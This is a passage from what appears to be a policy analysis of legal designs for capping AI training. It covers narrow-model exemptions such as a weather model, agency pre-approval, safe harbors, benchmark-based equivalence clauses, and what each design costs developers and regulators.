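The weather service needs a way to exceed the cap, and rules that only extend or reduce protection below the cap don't provide one. The EU's distribution rule does, because crossing 30% only ends the exemption. SB 1047's limited duty exemption did too, because the weather model would score close to zero on general benchmarks, well below an existing harmless model.

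The exemption should depend on the listed precursor capabilities rather than on how narrow the model is. MegaSyn, the drug-discovery tool described earlier, was narrow but good at finding toxic molecules. Under a ban, the exemption should also require the agency's approval before training begins. If the weather service certified itself and was wrong, it would already have trained the system the cap was meant to prevent.

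A legislature could reduce the agency's work by letting it approve a type of model once instead of approving each training run. For example, after the agency approved one weather model, later ones with the same kinds of data and output would need only a short notice. A weather service that began training its model on computer code would have to apply again.

### What the designs cost developers and regulators

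Under a withdrawable safe harbor, a developer can predict whether it will be punished but not how long it can keep its model, which may matter more to investors. Ordinary cases take the regulator little work, because most developers never hear from it. A dangerous case is much harder, since the regulator has to find the model, prove that it has a precursor capability and act before anyone copies it.

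An equivalence clause makes planning hardest for developers near the reference score. Suppose a company expects its model to score 60 on a scale where 70 triggers the ban, but such forecasts are often wrong by 15 points. The company might cancel the project even though the model would probably have been legal. A company expecting a score of 20 doesn't have this problem. The regulator also has to replace tests that models have memorized and keep the new scores comparable with the old ones. It has to keep some questions secret, which makes the rule even less predictable.

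Conditional protection is the most predictable arrangement in one important respect, because a developer controls whether it tests, stops and reports. But it doesn't control the test results, so it can't promise investors a finished product. This arrangement also needs the largest permanent staff. If 200 harmless runs a year each had a 34% chance of a false alarm, the agency would have to review about 68 of them, more than one a week, in addition to the dangerous ones. The EU's 36-person model evaluation unit might manage that many reviews if it had few other duties. But slow reviews would leave expensive chips idle, and companies would press the agency to let them resume before it had finished.

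Under split consequences, individuals know whether they could go to prison, but their companies have very little certainty about what will happen to the model. The regulator needs fewer people than under conditional protection because it does not have to read a report on every positive test. But it needs lawyers and evaluators who can justify an order within days, and it needs another source of information to replace those reports, such as inspections or reports from employees.

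A legislature could also combine conditional protection with split consequences. A developer that tested and stopped would owe no fine, one that reported a few days late would owe a modest fine, and the agency could halt the model in either case. Developers would have more rules to follow but would face fewer sudden changes in their legal position. An equivalence clause would be harder to add, because it would treat an unexpectedly capable model as above the cap, and conditional protection covers only developers below it. A developer could therefore lose its protection because of the test result it had to report. The statute could avoid this by using the FLOP count alone to determine who qualifies for protection and the test score to determine which systems must stop.
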